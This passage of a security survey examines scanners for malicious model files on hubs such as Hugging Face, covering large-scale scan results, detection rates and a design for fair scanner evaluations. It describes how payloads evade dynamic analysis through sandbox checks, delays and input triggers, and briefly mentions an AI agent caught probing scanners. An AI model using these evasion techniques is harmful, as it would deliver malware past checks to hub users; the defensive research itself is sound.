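A payload can try to evade dynamic analysis by delaying its action. If it only pauses during loading, the tool will still detect it unless the tool times out first. Waiting until someone uses the model is more effective, because ModelTracer and DynaHug stop monitoring once the model has loaded. ModelShield labelled 19 of its 41 malicious models as acting after loading. The true number must be lower, because the 19 include the reverse shell, which starts during loading. However, Ali and Case describe files that load quietly and do harm only when something calls the loaded object.

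A payload can also check for signs of a test machine, such as a virtual processor or a monitoring program, and do nothing if it finds any. Nambiar and colleagues assume that the attacker does not use anti-debugging techniques, which include checks for a monitoring program, but they did try some evasive payloads in a supplementary test. The assumption matters because DynaHug, ModelTracer and RE-MOAT all trace programs through ptrace, a Linux feature that a monitored program can detect.

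Payloads that need a certain input are even harder to observe. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the payload runs only if the input begins with three particular tokens in order. A random input, like those ModelShield generates, has a 1 in 32,000³ chance of matching, or about 1 in 33 trillion.

Some payloads escape detection without any such precaution, like the four Windows files that ModelShield missed in the PickleBall collection. Others go undetected because the framework crashes before they can run. Ali and Case ran static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, checked the flagged files by hand, and confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield had missed three of these, two of which had crashed the framework's parser. A crash may mean that the file is broken, or that it targets a parser weakness in another version of the framework.

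### ModelTracer's mixed results

Pradhan and colleagues published one of the few direct tests of payloads meant to avoid observation. They made five versions of each ShadowPickle attack: an ordinary payload that reads the list of user accounts, one that delivers the attack in stages, one that checks for a virtual machine, one that waits before acting, and one with disguised code. ModelTracer flagged 11 of the 15 files.

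| Payload | PyPI | External module | Overwritten module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Staged | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Checks for a virtual machine | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Delayed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Disguised code | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The table has only one file in each cell, so it can't support precise conclusions. Checking for a virtual machine was the most effective evasion, but ModelTracer also missed a payload that made no attempt to hide, so not every miss is due to evasion. In one of the files that checked for a virtual machine, the payload would only read a file and print it, so ModelTracer would probably have missed it on a physical machine too.

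Disguising the code made the attack easier to find because it required an extra package, which several static scanners did not recognise or treated as suspicious. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocked the disguised version of the overwritten-module attack but had let the other four versions through.

ModelTracer has a wider gap that attackers can exploit without any special trick, because a payload that only writes a file makes none of the system calls on ModelTracer's list. Such a payload can still do serious harm, for example by changing a file that the computer will run the next day, after the trace has ended.

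### Is there nothing to defend against?

RE-MOAT has no countermeasures against payloads that hide from dynamic analysis, and Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that it would withstand an attacker who tries to evade it. They know of no model found in the wild that uses such techniques, so they consider the omission a reflection of current threats rather than a design oversight.

That is a fair account of a research prototype's priorities, but the absence of sightings is weak evidence that such models don't exist. Suppose that a hub contains n evasive models and that each has a probability d of being noticed, independently of the others. The probability that nobody notices any of them is:

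P(no sightings) = (1 − d)ⁿ

With 50 such models and a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing none is about 1 in 70,000, so a lack of sightings would be strong evidence that there are far fewer than 50. If the chance of noticing each one is only 2%, the chance of noticing none rises to 36%, and a lack of sightings would be very weak evidence.

For dynamic tools, d is low because an evasive payload is by definition one that they fail to observe. RE-MOAT's scan of Hugging Face ran on Linux and monitored only model loading. Static scanners raise d somewhat, since they can flag a dangerous function whether or not it would run, and a person can then read the code and find the evasion check. The sample of 10,000 models is a small test of this approach. Ali and Case don't describe any model found in it as checking for a sandbox, but the sample did include malicious models that a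 dynamic tool had missed. The test couldn't reveal models that evade both static and dynamic tools.

Attackers have also had little reason to evade dynamic analysis, because the scanners that Hugging Face describes publicly mostly read files without running the models. This would change if hubs adopted dynamic analysis. Attackers could then test their files against dynamic tools too, since ModelShield's code is public.

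### Countermeasures and their limits

Analysts of ordinary malware have studied this problem since at least 2008, and several of their remedies would carry over to models. One is to make the test machine look real by removing signs of virtualisation or using physical hardware. However, some signs of virtualisation always remain, and physical machines are expensive and slow to restore after each test. Many people run models on rented virtual machines, so an attacker whose payload never runs on a virtual machine would miss some of the most valuable targets.

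A tool can also hide its monitor by running it in the kernel, as ModelShield does. ModelShield's hooks, however, run in the same process as the model, where a payload might tamper with them. Tampering would do limited damage because the kernel program would still record the process's system calls.

Sandboxes can handle simple delays by shortening pauses or moving the clock forward, though a payload may detect that the clock is wrong. For hidden conditions, an analyst can force a program down both branches of each decision, but n independent yes-or-no decisions produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 decisions. Running a model in several environments and comparing the traces is more practical and would also help with Windows payloads and missing packages, but each extra environment requires another full run.

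A payload that steals keys has to find some first, so the scanner's machine should contain fake keys and passwords in the usual places. These are easy to add, but outside connections are harder to handle. If the sandbox blocks them, a staged payload can't fetch its next stage, although the tool will still detect the attempt. Allowing them may make the scanner part of a real attack.

RE-MOAT's strict lists may offer some protection that its designers did not plan. A payload that reads a system file during PyTorch loading to check whether it is running on a virtual machine would raise an alarm, because the file is not on the list. A payload that waits for a certain date could check it without raising an alarm, because RE-MOAT allows models to read the time, and some processor checks need no system call. Digregorio and colleagues report no test of RE-MOAT against either kind of check.

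The most direct way to catch payloads that do not run is to read the file as well. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, weights-only mode refused all ten PyPI and external-module files, whether or not they waited or checked for a virtual machine. Together, ModelTracer and weights-only mode would have stopped 14 of the 15 files, missing only the overwritten-module file that checks for a virtual machine, because it named an approved function and did nothing that ModelTracer looks for.

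## Large scans of public model hubs

Controlled tests measure which attacks a tool can detect. To estimate how many malicious models a hub contains, researchers have run detectors on large numbers of real uploads and examined whatever the detectors flagged. Four teams have published such scans of Hugging Face. The two from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because the hub has more than quadrupled since then.

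| Scan | Sample | Method | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | Load each file and search the trace for a few suspicious calls | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 repositories | Extract code from the files and analyse it without running it | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | 77,974 model files | Load each file and flag any action not on a list of expected ones | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
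| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 newly uploaded models | Load and run each model and look for patterns of attack | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, up to August 2026 | 224,164 models | The same | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

### Why the rates differ

The last column can't be read as a trend because two of the scans counted files and the others counted repositories or models. Zhao and colleagues' scan included 133,058 empty repositories, and leaving those out raises the rate to about 1 in 6,300.

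The scans also differed in timing. Zhao and colleagues examined everything publicly available in mid-2024, so they could not see malicious models that Hugging Face or the uploaders had already removed. Ali and Case examined models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found each malicious one between six hours and 23 days after it appeared. By September, 12 of these 41 malicious models had disappeared from the hub, so a scan that month could not have found them.

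Digregorio and colleagues selected repositories last updated in 2025 that matched the keywords "pytorch" or "keras". This may have excluded some malicious models, because someone who uploads a file in a hurry may not add a description or tags. The researchers also set aside 10,815 of the 88,789 files collected (12%) because these needed packages that were not installed. At the rate found in the rest, those files would contain about three more malicious models. The true number could be higher, since some payloads deliberately call functions from less common packages. The scan covered only loading, not inference.

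The rate that Casey and colleagues found is surprisingly high, because their files apparently came from the 4,023 most-downloaded repositories and malicious models usually have few downloads. Nine of their 14 finds contained the same reverse shell with different addresses. Zhao and colleagues found very similar code in ten models from a single account, so the two scans may have counted some of the same models. In a sample this small, one busy uploader can account for most of the result.

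### Attacks and demonstrations

Most of the malicious models in the recent scans seem to come from people testing scanners. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware. One is the reverse shell from March 2026. The other imitated a LoRA file, a small add-on that adapts an existing model to a new task. While loading, it started a shell, collected the user's name, the list of accounts and the computer's settings, and sent them to outside servers over an encrypted web connection.

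The repository names suggest that most of the others were meant to demonstrate ways past scanners. Of the 41 names, 31 contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), and 11 mention ModelScan. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the models. Protect AI pays bounties for ways to get past its scanner, which may explain many of these uploads. When ModelShield found them, 35 of the 41 had no downloads.

However, a name is weak evidence of what an uploader intended. The two models that Ali and Case call real malware also have "test" in their repository or account names, and an attacker might well want an upload to look like an experiment. A demonstration can also be dangerous to someone who loads it. One demonstration with "bypass" in its name matched ModelShield's patterns for remote control and had 192 downloads, compared with 108 for the reverse shell.

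Two of the 105 models found by August were also real malware, according to Ali and Case. The first was disguised as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started shells while loading. ModelShield found it within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Most of these downloads probably came from automated programs, since the model was unknown and so new. The second was disguised as a Llama model, read the history of commands typed on the machine, and opened a reverse shell.

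Over both periods, Ali and Case found 146 malicious models, or about 1 in 2,300. They found four cases of real malware, or about 1 in 82,000. The second figure is the better starting point for estimating how often users meet a real attack.

The other scans only roughly separate harmless tests from attacks. In the scan by Casey and colleagues, five of the 14 models only opened a web browser, listed the files in a folder or printed a message. The other nine were the reverse shells. Zhao and colleagues reviewed their finds by hand and put researchers' experiments in a separate category, but their text does not give a total. They also note that the ten reverse shells from one account were labelled "for research use" and carried a warning against downloading, yet connected to outside servers. Digregorio and colleagues confirmed that all 23 of their finds were malicious, with payloads ranging from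 system commands to reverse shells, but did not separate tests from attacks. Their tool ignores payloads that only print text, so the 23 exclude the mildest demonstrations.

Ali and Case found nothing malicious in scans of 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, but this doesn't show that attackers avoid those hubs. At the rate for Hugging Face, they would have found about 16 malicious models, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. However, most of the models counted as malicious on Hugging Face were demonstrations, many of them aimed at scanners that Hugging Face uses, and there is little reason to upload those elsewhere. If we count only real malware, the expected number for the two hubs together is less than one.

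### What the scans missed

The number of malicious models a scan finds depends on how many are on the hub and how many of those the tool can detect. To separate the two, someone has to check the models the tool passed for malicious ones it missed.

Casey and colleagues inspected 383 randomly chosen models, found none that were malicious, and concluded that their tracer had missed nothing. The check was too small to support this. Suppose the tracer had missed 14 malicious files, as many as it found. The chance that a random sample of 383 would include none of them is

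(1 − 14/12,973)³⁸³ ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. Malicious models are so rare that a random sample would have to be very large to reveal the missed ones.

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with four static scanners on its 41 finds from the spring:

| Static scanner | Caught (of 41) | Recall | Main reasons for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 12 | 29% | Functions missing from its denylist, containers it could not read |
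| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 23 | 56% | The same |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 33 | 80% | Containers it could not read |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 38 | 93% | Three scans that never finished |

These percentages are biased because the set contains only models that ModelShield caught. It excludes any malicious model that a static scanner detected but ModelShield missed. ModelShield's own score of 41 out of 41 is therefore no evidence of its recall. ModelShield at first passed one of the 41 as benign, and only GPT-5.5's review of the traces revealed that it was malicious.

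The types of model in the set also make ModelScan and PickleScan look worse. People uploaded many of these files to show that one of the two scanners would miss them. The low recall therefore fairly reflects the risk from attackers who test their files in advance, but it probably understates how well the scanners detect files from other attackers.

Ali and Case conclude that they found models that no other scanner they tested detected, but their breakdown by file format doesn't support this. Fickling caught all 19 of the models in plain pickle files, and ModelAudit caught all 22 in other formats, so the two together would have caught all 41. Fickling's result is less impressive because it also flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall collection. Still, the breakdown suggests that ModelShield's main advantage on this set was having few false alarms.

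Hugging Face's own malware scanner did worse than any of the four. When Ali and Case scanned the models, the hub had flagged six of the 41 and some of the files in a seventh. One of the six, the model that sent out account information, was still available in September 2026. It is not clear why the hub flagged so few when PickleScan, which it uses, caught 23 in the researchers' run. The hub may have been running a different version or treating some findings as too minor for a warning.

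To correct part of the bias, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and inspected every model that at least one scanner flagged. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which 8 were malicious and 557 were harmless and used a listed function for an ordinary purpose. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8 malicious models.

This check is much more efficient than a random sample. If 8 in 10,000 models are malicious, a random sample of 565 would probably include one malicious model or none. The check gives ModelShield a recall of 63%, close to its 56% on the PickleBall files, although eight models are too few for a precise estimate. If ModelShield caught the same share of malicious models throughout the spring scan, the 105,000 models contained about 66 malicious ones instead of 41.

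Even 66 could be too low, since some models may evade both kinds of tool. The check also covered only model files. Siddiq and colleagues found that 36,697 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.7%, contain custom Python code for loading the model. They ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories they had collected. None reported anything in that code, but these tools mainly examine stored model files.

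### False alarms when malicious models are rare

A scanner that does well on a balanced test set can be almost unusable on a hub. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a hub scans 100,000 models with ModelScan, and the scanner performs as it did on the PickleBall files, with a recall of 89% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%. If malicious models are as common as Ali and Case found in the spring (41 in 105,000), about 39 of the 100,000 are malicious. The scanner flags 35 of these and about 6,300 harmless models. Its precision is 0.55%, so one alarm in 180 is real. On the PickleBall files, a quarter of which are malicious, the same rates gave a precision of 82%.

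At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than 1,000 hours to review them all, or about six months of full-time work. The review would uncover 35 malicious models, of which one or two would be real malware and the rest demonstrations. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.035%, or 35 false alarms per 100,000 models.

An estimate of 6,300 false alarms is probably too high for a real hub. The PickleBall collection contains only pickle models, while many Hugging Face repositories use only formats that cannot call a function. In the check on 10,000 models, the four static scanners combined wrongly flagged 5.6%, so ModelScan alone can't have flagged more than that.

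An older count suggests a much lower false-positive rate. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses of the attribute-lookup function that caused all of ModelScan's false alarms on the PickleBall files, and found none malicious. Even if each use was in a different repository, fewer than 0.7% of the non-empty repositories would contain one. With a false-positive rate of 0.7%, the scanner in the example would raise about 700 false alarms, and its precision would be roughly 5%.

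Recall is also likely to be lower on a hub than on the PickleBall files. ModelScan detected 29% of ModelShield's finds. At that recall, the scanner would flag only 11 of the 39 malicious models, and its precision would be between 0.2% and 1.6%, depending on which false-positive rate is more accurate.

The same function made up 95% of the suspicious items that Zhao and colleagues list for model files in the first stage of their own analysis. After they examined how models used it and set it aside, only 185 items remained, and the scan ended with 91 malicious models. Checking a function's arguments as well as its name thus removed most of the items to review with very little extra effort.

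Most of the models flagged in Protect AI's public database of unsafe models are probably not malicious. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, counted 16,977 Hugging Face models in the database as of January 2026. The hub had about 2.1 million models at the time, according to Siddiq and colleagues, so roughly 1 in 120 had an entry, about 20 times the rate at which Ali and Case found malicious models. Many entries may be reasonable warnings about a risky format or operation.

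Nguyen and colleagues accept the entries as given and examine how developers use the models. They found that 3,757 of the models appear in the code of at least one open-source project on GitHub. One, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appears in 449 repositories. The recurring code patterns they extracted showed no sign that developers had checked where a model came from. They conclude that scanning files is not enough to protect users, because developers who use flagged models don't act on the warnings. That may be right, but developers may also have learned that a warning on a popular model is usually a false alarm. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing which of the 16,977 models are actually malicious.

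### Running time

Dynamic analysis is slower than reading a file, but by less than one might expect. Ali and Case measured how long each tool took per model, excluding download time. The last column shows how many models one copy of the tool could process in a day at its mean speed.

| Tool | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | 90% finished within (seconds) | Models per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
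| Fickling | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 411,000 |
| PickleScan | 0.07 | 3.26 | 4.08 | 27,000 |
| ModelScan | 2.33 | 3.44 | 4.46 | 25,000 |
| ModelAudit | 2.45 | 5.60 | 11.05 | 15,000 |
| DynaHug | 3.54 | 9.55 | 19.98 | 9,000 |
| ModelShield | 12.34 | 17.79 | 35.47 | 4,900 |

Ali and Case estimate that ModelShield can scan 4,856 models a day, based on its mean scan time. Its median of 12.3 seconds would suggest about 7,000, but the mean is the right figure for throughput because a few slow models take up much of the time. Running all four static scanners one after another takes 12.5 seconds on average, about 70% as long as ModelShield. A hub that combines several static tools for better coverage therefore saves little computing time and has many more false alarms to review.

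Hugging Face had 3.27 million public model repositories when Düzgün scanned it in November 2026. If each held one model, a single copy of ModelShield would need about 670 days to check them all, and 100 copies would need a week. Ali and Case ran three copies on one desktop workstation, each in a virtual machine with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, so a large hub could easily afford the hardware for 100 copies.

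The actual computing time would be higher because repositories often contain several model files. Digregorio and colleagues found an average of 2.2 in the repositories they selected. If every file needed its own run, the total would rise to about 1,500 days of computing. ModelShield also skipped files larger than 5 gigabytes and gave each model at most 300 seconds. Raising these limits would take more time and memory, but keeping them would leave a gap that attackers could use. Downloading is a serious obstacle for outside researchers, though less so for the hub, which already stores the files. The collection that Zhao and colleagues analysed in 2024 already took up 179 terabytes, including datasets.

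A hub needs to scan everything only once, and can then concentrate on new and changed files. Hugging Face grew by nearly 1.2 million repositories between January and late November 2026, or about 3,600 a day. One copy of ModelShield could just about keep up with that rate, and a few more would cover updates to older repositories and models with several files.

Reviewing the alarms would be harder to keep up with than running the scans. If the static scanners flagged new repositories at the same rate as in the check on 10,000 models, they would produce about 200 alarms a day, and about three of those would be real.

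## What an evaluation of scanners at scale would require

A hub choosing a scanner needs to know how many attacks the scanner would stop and how much work its alarms would create. No test so far measures both well for a whole hub. Evaluations of ordinary malware detectors have had similar problems for years. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in each. Unrepresentative samples affected 90% of the papers at least partly. In 73%, the detector benefited from information that its users would not have in practice.

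A test that avoids these errors could have four parts:

| Part | Contents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uploads | 100,000 recent repositories, chosen at random within each format and hub | False alarms, running cost |
| Attacks found on hubs | Every malicious model reported in the same period, whoever found it | Recall on attacks that people use |
| Built attacks | 60 unpublished attack families, ten files each, with a clean twin of every file | Recall by format, phase and type of attack |
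| Adaptive attacks | Files that the scanner catches, which a test team then tries to get past it | Resistance to an attacker who keeps trying |

### Choosing the files

A simple random sample would contain too few files in the rarer formats. TensorFlow and Keras made up only 0.8% of the models that Ali and Case scanned, so 10,000 random models would include about 80 of them. The tester should therefore take extra files from rare formats, then weight each format's results by its share of the hub. If w is a format's share and f is the scanner's false-positive rate on that format, the rate for the whole hub is the sum of w × f over all formats. For example, if pickle-based files make up 30% of a hub and cause false alarms 4% of the time, while the other 70% do so 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is 1.27%. The unweighted rate from a sample with equal numbers of each would be 2.05%.

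Harmless and malicious files should come from similar sources. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector, Drebin, on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and its recall was 96%. When all the apps came from Google Play, recall fell to 85%. Google Play's web address had been one of the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app. A model scanner could similarly tell files apart by size or source if the harmless files were large, popular models and the malicious ones were tiny files from new accounts.

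Clean twins guard against this. Each has the same model and unusual container as its malicious counterpart but no payload, so a scanner that flags both has reacted to the container.

The attacks built for the evaluation should cover loading, inference and training, with recall reported separately for each phase. They should also include chat templates that make a model give dangerous instructions, which a system call trace may not reveal. *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (Miller, Hund and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, offers a starting point. Its latest version adds a criterion for sandboxes that send a model a fixed set of prompts and report how it behaves, but leaves the choice of prompts to another AMTSO group. For this evaluation, the prompts should include ordinary requests, since one of the malicious templates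 found in November 2026 reacted to a common phrase.

### Labelling them

Every file needs two labels, one for what it could do and one for what it did, because researchers disagree about which makes a file malicious. The second label should state the operating system, the installed packages and the phase, so that a Windows payload is recorded as having a harmful effect on Windows and none on Linux. With both labels, a tester could calculate recall under either definition without regrouping the files.

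The tester must also confirm that each attack built for the evaluation is a real threat, a step AMTSO calls "conviction". The tester would load each file on an isolated machine set up like an ordinary user's, run some typical inputs and perhaps a short round of training, and check that the payload acts. This machine should differ from the scanners' machines, or the test would leave out payloads that act only outside a sandbox. The same machine can test protective loaders such as PyTorch's weights-only mode. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) describes exposing a computer to a live threat as more realistic than asking a product to scan a stored file.

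For ordinary uploads, two people should review each flagged file without knowing which scanner flagged it, and a third should settle disagreements. Some files will remain uncertain. Arp and colleagues warn against removing these from the test, since the remaining files may be easier to classify. The tester can instead calculate each score twice, counting the uncertain files first as malicious and then as harmless.

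Scanner verdicts are a poor substitute for this review. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (not the TensorAbuse team) had 65 antivirus engines on VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. More than half of the verdict changes reversed the next day. Yet 104 of 115 papers that relied on VirusTotal had used results from a single moment. To check the engines' accuracy, the team made new samples from known ransomware and ran each one to confirm that it still worked.

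### Testing on newer attacks

An evaluation should test scanners on attacks their developers have not seen. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The Drebin detector's F1 score was 0.85 when they mixed apps from all years for training and testing, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones. Random mixing puts variants of the same malware in both the training and test sets, so many test files closely resemble files the detector was trained on.

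Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

1. All training files are older than all test files.
2. The harmless and malicious test files come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in real use.

For a scanner with hand-written rules, the "training files" are whatever its developers had seen when they wrote the rules. The tester should therefore freeze the scanner's version on a set date and test it only on later uploads and unpublished attacks. Whole attack families must be new, because once one file from a family has appeared in a paper, changing its payload or container doesn't make it a fair test of unknown attacks.

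The third condition is impractical for model files. At the rate Ali and Case found, about 1 malicious model in 2,300, a test with 600 malicious files would need about 1.4 million benign ones. The tester can instead measure recall and the false-positive rate separately and calculate precision for the hub's actual prevalence. This works if the malicious and benign samples are each representative.

AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) points out that a tester can't rerun a test of an online scanner under the same conditions. All such scanners should therefore receive each file at the same time. The main score should use the first verdict, because users can download a model as soon as it appears. Repeating the scan after a day, a week and a month would show how quickly each vendor starts detecting files its scanner missed at first.

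Vendors should know about the test but not receive the files. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to send vendors a test plan between two months and five working days before the test starts. It also defines a "golden sample" as a version of a product built to do well in a test and never given to ordinary users. Testers can avoid testing one by downloading the public version before they send the plan.

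### An attacker who keeps trying

Arp and colleagues consider it mandatory to test a detector against an attacker who adapts to it, preferably one who knows how the detector works. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) likewise refers researchers to a decade of work on building such tests properly.

For each scanner, a test team would start with 60 files that the scanner catches and receive a fixed number of verdicts per file, say 10 or 100. The team could change the file after each verdict, and would succeed if the scanner passed the file and the payload still worked on the user's machine. The result would be the share of files that succeeded within each limit. The team should see only the detail that the hub shows uploaders. If a scanner's code is public, the team should also be able to run unlimited tests on its own computers, as a real attacker would.

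The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each new variant has a probability q of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k variants passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For a scanner that catches 98% of variants, q is 2%. An attacker with 10 attempts would succeed 18% of the time, and one with 100 attempts 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker will do better than this by learning from each verdict and worse by repeating the same idea.

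Counting attempts is better than counting hours of work, because an AI agent like the one JFrog caught in November 2026 can easily make many attempts. A test team should include such agents, working in an isolated copy of the hub.

### Scoring unclear results

Scanners often return something other than "safe" or "unsafe", so a tester should report results for two hub policies:

| Scanner's result | Hub publishes unless the file is "unsafe" | Hub publishes only if the file is "safe" |
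|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Suspicious" | Published | Held for review |
| Crash or timeout | Published | Held for review |
| Unsupported format | Published | Held for review |
| Missing package | Published | Held for review |
| "Safe" or "no issue" | Published | Published |

A crash, a timeout or an unsupported format should not count as a detection, because the scanner has not recognised anything. Such a failure can still stop an attack under the stricter policy, so the tester should report stopped attacks and detections separately. A "suspicious" verdict counts as a detection only if the hub acts on it. The tester must apply the same rules to harmless files and count every unnecessary hold as an error.

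A hub's policy on files that get no verdict can considerably change how good a scanner looks. ModelAudit caught 38 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found and hung on the other three. Its detection rate is 93% if the hub publishes those three and 100% if it holds them. A hub that holds such files would also have had to hold the 12% of files on which RE-MOAT gave no verdict in its scan of Hugging Face.

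To evaluate combinations of scanners, the tester needs to keep every tool's result on every file. Two scanners that each catch 80% of attacks would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same files. Zhu, Shi and colleagues found that some groups of antivirus engines agreed so closely that researchers should not treat them as independent. Model scanners can agree just as closely. ModelScan and PickleScan, for example, raised the same 16 false alarms. The useful figures for an additional scanner are the numbers of attacks only it catches and false alarms only it raises.

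The tester should also choose the combinations of scanners in advance. Seven scanners can form 127 different combinations, and the one that happens to do best on the test files will probably do worse on new files.

A single overall score would hide most of this. Miller and colleagues rate a sandbox's features from 0 to 10, take a weighted sum, and rescale the totals so that the worst product in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 100. Two products with totals of 80 and 82 would therefore score 0 and 100. Adding a third product with a total of 40 would raise the first product's score from 0 to 95. Their list of features is more useful than the score, especially the countermeasures against payloads that delay their action or check for a sandbox.

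### How many files are enough

A perfect result on a small sample can conceal a serious error rate. If a scanner raises no false alarms on n harmless files, the highest false-positive rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 files, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%. On a hub with 3.27 million repositories, that would mean up to about 39,000 false alarms. RE-MOAT raised none on about 78,000 files, which lowers the limit to 0.004%, or about 126 false alarms. These limits hold only if the files are a random sample of the hub, and neither set was. The totals are also based on one file per repository. Digregorio and colleagues found an average of 2.2 model files per repository, which would raise RE-MOAT's limit to about 280 false alarms.

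The sample of ordinary uploads must be large because a good scanner's false-positive rate is hard to measure on a small one. For half of a scanner's alarms to be correct at the prevalence Ali and Case found, that rate must be around 0.035% or lower. A tester could establish this with about 8,600 harmless files if the scanner raised no false alarms. But a good scanner with a true rate of 0.01% would raise at least one false alarm on a sample that size more than half the time. On 100,000 files it would raise about 10, and a count of 10 would put the true rate between 0.005% and 0.018%.

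Recall is harder to measure because malicious files are so rare. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 uploads, ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 malicious models, or 63%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%, so the result is consistent with both a poor tool and a very good one.

To measure a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a tester needs

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

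independent malicious files. At 1 in 2,300, finding that many would mean searching about 570,000 models with a method that missed nothing. If only real malware counts, at 1 in 82,000, the search would cover 20 million models, several times as many as Hugging Face has. Files found on hubs can't provide a precise answer, so a test also needs built attacks.

Built attacks are easy to multiply, but files from one family tend to give the same result. If N files come in families of m, they are worth about

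N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent files, where ρ runs from 0, when results within a family are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. With 60 families of ten files and a ρ of 0.9, the 600 files are worth about 66. That gives a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way. Reducing it to five would take about four times as many families, which may be more than anyone could invent for one test. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

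Comparing two scanners takes less data, because both scan the same files and only the disagreements matter. Suppose one scanner catches 12 attack families that the other misses, and misses 3 that the other catches. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only 3.5% of the time.

### A staged pipeline

A hub doesn't have to choose between static and dynamic analysis. Digregorio and colleagues suggest using static checks to reject known attacks cheaply, restricted loaders to limit what a file can do, and dynamic analysis for attacks that the other two miss. A pipeline could work like this:

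1. A static check blocks files that contain a known attack. It clears files that have nothing to run, such as a valid safetensors file with no code or chat template beside it.
2. A restricted loader tries to open the remaining files. It clears those that need only approved functions and pass ordinary data to them.
3. A dynamic scanner loads and runs whatever is left.
4. A person reviews alarms and files that no stage could examine.

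To measure the cost, the tester multiplies each stage's running time by the share of files that reach it. Suppose that the static check takes 3.3 seconds and settles 80% of files, and that the restricted loader takes 5 seconds and settles half of the rest. The last 10% then go to a dynamic scanner that needs 17.8 seconds. The average is

3.3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 17.8 ≈ 6.1 seconds per model

compared with 17.8 seconds for running everything. That is a large saving for a first scan of the whole hub, which would take one machine about 230 days instead of 670. For the roughly 3,600 new repositories a day, however, it saves less than 12 hours of one machine's time. A hub therefore has little reason to clear a doubtful new file early just to avoid running it.

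If an early stage clears a malicious file, the later stages never check it. The tester should record which stage cleared each malicious file, then remove one stage at a time and measure how the number of missed attacks and the cost of scanning change. The ShadowPickle attack with an overwritten module is a good test of the second stage because it gets past restricted loaders.

Human review takes the most time. At ten minutes each, the 565 models that static scanners flagged in Ali and Case's check would take 94 hours to review. If the hub reviewed only the models that ModelShield also flagged, and ModelShield raised no false alarms, reviewers would have five models to check, but three malicious models would get through. Two of those three had crashed the framework, so a hub that also held files after a crash would miss only one. Nobody has reported how many harmless models this rule would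 hold.

The evaluation should plot missed attacks against overhead, which includes computing, review time and delays to harmless models. One pipeline is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on both measures. After adopting a pipeline, the hub could send a random 1% of cleared files through every stage. That would be about 36 new repositories a day, enough to notice a common failure but far too few to measure rare ones.

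### Conducting the test safely

Testers could avoid putting working attacks on public pages by submitting files, with the hub's permission, to a private area that uses the same scanners as the public site. If the test has to use public pages, testers should agree with the hub on a removal time and label the files clearly, though a label may affect how a scanner or reviewer treats them.

Payloads should be harmless but do more than print a message. A suitable payload would run on a closed network, read a fake key placed on the test machine, and try to send it to a server the tester controls. Any real malware in the test should run only on the same network, so that it can't contact its maker or attack anyone else.

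Testers who find real malware should report it immediately. Ali and Case reported the reverse shell from March 2026 to Hugging Face, which removed the model within two days, and to Amazon's cloud service, which acted against the attacker's server it was hosting. Testers should also check a flagged model by hand before naming it publicly, since a false accusation could harm its developer.

New evasion techniques need a different schedule, because vendors can prepare for an attack once they know about it. The tester should finish scoring quickly, send vendors the evidence, give them time to fix the problem or dispute the result, and replace the disclosed attack families before the next test. If attackers are already using a flaw, the tester should report it to vendors without waiting for scoring to finish.

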